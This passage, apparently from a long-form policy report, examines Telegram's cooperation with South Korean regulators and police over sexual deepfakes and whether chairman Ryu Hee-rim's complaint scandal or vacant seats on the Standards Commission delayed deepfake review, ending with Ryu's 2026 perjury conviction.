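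The Communications Commission obtained a further concession from Telegram. It contacted the company on 7 November and announced on 19 November that Telegram had appointed a youth protection officer, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Closed Communications Commission investigation into distribution of deepfake sexual abuse materials*. Kim Tae-kyu still said that day that Telegram should "be more responsible". When The Korea Times (2024) asked about illegal content on the service, a Telegram spokesperson invited the newspaper to send links so that moderators could investigate. This suggests that the company still relied at least partly on outsiders to find such content.

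### Which promises can be checked

The promise to work with the police has the best evidence behind it. By March 2025 officers were exchanging an average of three inquiries and responses a day with Telegram. The company replied within 24 hours and complied with more than 90 percent of requests, according to The Korea Times' *Telegram assists police crackdown, but offenders move to other encrypted apps* (2025). Choi (2025) reported in *Telegram increases cooperation with South Korean police in criminal investigations* that by June its compliance rate since October 2024 had passed 95 percent, and that it had handed over more than 1,000 sets of user data, including subscriber details and connection records.

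These rates come from the police, who had no obvious reason to make Telegram look good. The rates also compare well with that of foreign platforms as a group, which replied to about 15,466 of 26,697 requests, or 58 percent, according to police data that Jung Min-ho reported in August 2026. Those data do not list Telegram separately, so they do not show whether its own rate had fallen.

But a reply to the police helps identify an offender and does not take a video down. The same distinction applies to the response times Telegram gave the Assembly in 2026. At the audit on 12 October, Sandeep Yadav, Telegram's chief operating and compliance officer, told Kim Woo-young of the Democratic Party that the company answered requests for material within two to ten hours. Seo's *제타·SNS 청소년 보호부터 인앱결제까지* (2026) makes clear that he meant investigators' requests for details of users involved in crimes. Those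 hours are not comparable with the 36-hour maximum of September 2024, which was for a different service.

According to ZDNet Korea, Yadav also told the committee that Telegram ran a 24-hour help desk for Korean regulators and police, who could also reach the company through an agent in South Korea. If so, Telegram had kept the promise of a permanent contact and met Lee Hae-min's demand for a domestic agent. Outsiders could verify both by asking the commission's successor whether its staff use the desk and who the agent is.

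His claim that sexual exploitation material on Telegram was declining is harder to test. Neither newspaper reported any figures from him to support it, and a decline could mean that offenders had gone elsewhere. By March 2025, the police had seen some of them move to other encrypted apps. "Zero tolerance" cannot be tested without an agreed measure of what Telegram tolerates, and testing the promise of regular talks would require a record of when the two sides met.

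Prompt deletion was the promise that mattered most to victims. It is simple to measure by counting the items the commission sent to Telegram and the items the company deleted, and recording how long each deletion took. The commission published the first two figures for September 2024 within days. Its successor's results for the first half of 2026 give no separate figure for Telegram. The record of 148 deletions out of 148 items therefore covers just over three weeks, while the company was under criminal investigation.

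## Whether the chairman or the vacant seats were to blame

The Science and Broadcasting Committee audited the Standards Commission separately so that it could question Ryu Hee-rim about an alleged scheme to solicit complaints, which largely explains why the reported exchanges of 21 October 2024 were mostly about him. He had missed the committee's hearing on 30 September, although he briefed the press about Telegram that day. In the exchanges that The Asia Business Daily reported, the opposition attacked Ryu and the ruling party blamed the opposition for the empty seats, but neither tied its argument to a delayed deepfake case.

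### The allegations against Ryu

In September 2023, Ryu, the commission's chairman, allegedly arranged in secret for relatives and acquaintances to file complaints that his own commission then judged. The complaints were about reports by several broadcasters alleging that Yoon, as a prosecutor, had quashed an investigation into Busan Savings Bank. The reports cited a recorded conversation between Kim Man-bae and Shin Hak-rim that Newstapa, an online news outlet, had published.

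Lee Hoon-gi said at the audit that Yoon had gained most from the complaints, and compared Ryu to the president's servant. Ryu called this "an excessive expression", and Lee replied that he would not listen to any more of Ryu's answers.

Han Min-su's questions were more relevant to how the commission chose its priorities. According to documents his office obtained, on 26 November 2023 Ryu told the director of the communications review bureau to submit an urgent agenda item. The item concerned a video of the president's wife receiving a luxury bag, which the online outlet Voice of Seoul had said it would release. Han's office said that an urgent submission meant blocking the video on YouTube. When asked why he had moved so quickly, Ryu said the commission acts swiftly "on matters that attract social attention".

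His answer suggests that the chairman could speed up a case and that publicity was a reason to do so. Sexual deepfakes had that publicity from late August 2024. Earlier in the year, most victims were probably private individuals whose cases no newspaper had covered. Publicity is a poor way to rank cases, because victims usually want as few people as possible to know the video exists.

Still, the order does not show that the bag video delayed the review of any deepfake, because Ryu gave it to the communications review bureau, and a separate bureau handled digital sex crime.

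### Who left the seats empty

The commission was already short of members in January 2024. On January 22, Yoon appointed Moon Jae-wan, a law professor, and Lee Jung-ok, a former KBS correspondent, to replace two dismissed members, Ok Si-chan and Kim Yoo-jin. That gave the ruling side six members and the opposition one, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Appoints Moon Jae-wan and Lee Jung-ok as Successors*. The newspaper said the other two seats were under discussion in the Assembly, but did not make clear whether the Assembly had failed to nominate anyone or Yoon had failed to appoint its nominees.

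The larger gap opened on 22 July 2024, when the terms for Yoon's three seats and four of the Assembly's six ended. The last two members, Kim Woo-seok and Heo Yeon-hoe, both ruling-party nominees, had until 5 August. These dates were foreseeable, since members serve three years and the previous president had filled the seats on 23 July and 6 August 2021.

The Asia Business Daily reported that nobody had put forward candidates for the four Assembly seats when Yoon filled his own three on 23 July. Kim Woo-seok and Heo joined Yoon's appointees in the secret ballot that made Ryu chairman.

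At the audit, Roh Jong-myeon asked whether any of the members who had made Ryu chairman was an opposition nominee, and none was. But Park Chung-kwon also had a point when he said the opposition was complaining about a situation it had helped to cause. The Speaker and the committee had not named candidates, and the opposition had enough votes to control the committee's choices.

The ruling party had some responsibility too. By convention, the president's side holds six of the nine seats, three of its own and three of the Assembly's. Kim Woo-seok and Heo held two of those Assembly seats, so of the four seats without a candidate, one should have gone to the ruling side and three to the opposition. But the ruling party would have needed the Speaker or an opposition-controlled committee to send its candidate's name to the president.

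The opposition had reason to doubt that nominating people would achieve much. In 2023, Yoon did not appoint Choi Min-hee, the Democratic Party's nominee to the separate Communications Commission. The Asia Business Daily's *Jinseongjun* reports that her party colleague Jin Seong-jun called this "dereliction of duty". A year later, Choi chaired the committee that audited Ryu. Even with three members on the Standards Commission, the opposition would also have been outvoted under the usual split. These reasons for distrust do not make Yoon responsible for the four vacant seats in July 2024, when he had no candidates to turn down.

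Yoon's side was responsible for the timing of the vote. Waiting for the opposition's nominees would probably not have changed the result, given the usual majority, but it would have answered Roh's objection.

The People Power Party had done much the same in opposition. The commission restarted in July 2021, after a six-month delay, with only seven of its nine seats filled because the party had not yet recommended candidates for the other two, according to Cha's *Forced Half Launch of 5th Term Broadcasting Review Committee*.

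### Whether either one delayed deepfake decisions

The 2021 delay shows how much harm vacancies can do. In March, when the commission apologised to victims of digital sex crime, it had a backlog of 70,000 online reviews. By the July launch the backlog had reached 158,000, an average increase of about 770 a day if both figures count the same kinds of case.

In the autumn of 2024, the commission was short of members but could still make decisions. Once Kim Woo-seok's and Heo's terms ended on 5 August, only Yoon's three appointees would have remained, unless the two stayed on or someone replaced them. At the audit, Park defended what he called a "two- or three-member system", which fits a commission of three. (The "two" probably refers to the Communications Commission, which had operated with two members for long periods.)

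The Standards Commission still held its emergency meeting on 28 August despite its vacant seats, and its monthly count of deepfake cases more than tripled in the last five months of the year. This is strong evidence against the claim that vacancies slowed deepfake review in 2024. The slower months came when more seats were filled and the ruling side had a large majority, so the opposition's failure to nominate members that summer cannot explain them.

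The monthly totals don't measure how carefully members reviewed the cases. Three members ruled on about 3,300 deepfakes a month, and on even more illegally filmed videos, so they could not have discussed each one at length. Staff must have done most of the assessment before the members voted. The vacancies may therefore have reduced scrutiny more than speed, though a sexual deepfake of a real person usually needs less debate than a disputed news report.

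Vacancies better explain the apparent halt in review at the end of 2025, after Ryu had left. By then the Democratic Party held the presidency as well as a majority in the Assembly, so it could not blame Yoon for leaving seats unfilled.

The case against Ryu is strongest for the first seven months of 2024. He could call extra meetings, and the bag video suggests that he could have a case brought forward quickly. If deepfakes were waiting for a decision in those months, he could have sped up the process and could not blame a hostile majority. But in the reported exchanges at the audit, no one cited a cancelled meeting or an employee's account of a delay.

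Ryu allegedly set up an inspection team to identify the whistleblower who had reported the complaints. This is the closest thing to evidence that staff were diverted, but The Asia Business Daily does not say that anyone on the team came from the digital sex crime bureau. Without such evidence, the claim that the scandal slowed deepfake review rests on the assumption that a commission in turmoil must do all its work badly, and the autumn figures are evidence against that.

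The dispute did use up much of a morning in which lawmakers could have asked Ryu how long victims waited.

### The proceedings against Ryu

Pressure on Ryu to resign grew over the winter. In January 2025, a joint statement published by Open Net Korea, *Ryu Hee-rim, the Korean Communication Standard Committee Chairperson, Must Resign Immediately!* (2025), criticised the commission for ordering a trade union confederation's website to be deleted. Citizens had used the site to text lawmakers in support of Yoon's impeachment. The commission said the site violated privacy and obstructed public duties.

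On 5 March, Ryu missed another committee inquiry into the alleged complaint scheme. At that inquiry, Jang Kyung-sik, a commission official who had previously denied the allegations, changed his testimony. Six days later, the committee voted to file charges against Ryu over his absence and urged him to resign. It also asked the Board of Audit and Inspection, the state auditor, to examine an alleged cover-up, because the commission had investigated internally and concluded it could not confirm any wrongdoing. All 12 opposition members voted in favour, while the ruling party's members opposed the vote and walked out, The Asia Business Daily reported.

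Ryu submitted his resignation on 25 April, citing his health, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ryu Heerim, Chairperson of the Korea Communications Standards Commission, Resigns*. Police were already investigating him.

In July 2025, Seoul's Yangcheon police station sent Ryu's case to prosecutors for alleged violations of the conflict-of-interest law but not for obstruction of business, according to Financial News' *Police Forward Former Broadcasting Commission Chair Ryu Hee-rim to Prosecution* (2025). Prosecutors asked for a new investigation into the alleged obstruction, and a unit of the Seoul Metropolitan Police took it over.

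That investigation was still open on 23 October 2025, when Ryu refused to take the oath at that year's audit. He had testified at the October 2024 audit, although The Asia Business Daily called the 2025 appearance his first before the Assembly in about 15 months. On 26 November 2026, the Seoul police sent the obstruction case to prosecutors after all. No court has yet ruled on whether Ryu solicited the complaints.

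On 1 December 2026, the Seoul Southern District Court convicted Ryu Hee-rim of perjury over his testimony to the 2024 audit and sentenced him to ten months in prison, suspended for two years, according to Cho Kyung-gun (2026), in *'국감 위증' 류희림, 1심서 징역 10개월에 집행유예 2년*. Prosecutors had asked for 18 months. A higher court could still overturn this first-instance judgment.

One of the false statements concerned Ryu's brother, who had filed a complaint about the broadcasts. Ryu told the audit that nobody had reported this to him. A commission employee testified that they had told him, and the court found that this account matched a written report, entry records and messages between colleagues (Jeon, 2026, *‘국감 위증’ 혐의 류희림 전 방심위원장, 1심서 징역형 집행유예*). The judges therefore accepted that the brother had complained and that Ryu knew. They did not decide whether Ryu had asked him to complain, which is the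 central allegation in the complaint case.

In the other statement, Ryu testified that he had met a Google vice president, Mark Erickson, at the company's headquarters in the United States and secured its cooperation in deleting illegal and harmful YouTube videos in South Korea. Ryu's lawyers argued that he and his accusers had merely interpreted Erickson's words differently. The court found that Ryu knew before the audit that Erickson had not promised prompt deletion. Prosecutors said he had exaggerated his achievements because he hoped for another term. He had already been given one by the time he testified in October, so that motive better fits any claims he made before July 2024.

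Ryu described Telegram's promises three weeks before he testified, and the Google finding is a reason to be careful with that account. The finding does not show that he invented or exaggerated the promises, and the deletions that Lee Dong-su reported for September support his account, although Lee worked for him. The commission's log of requests and Telegram's replies would be better evidence of what the company agreed to delete.
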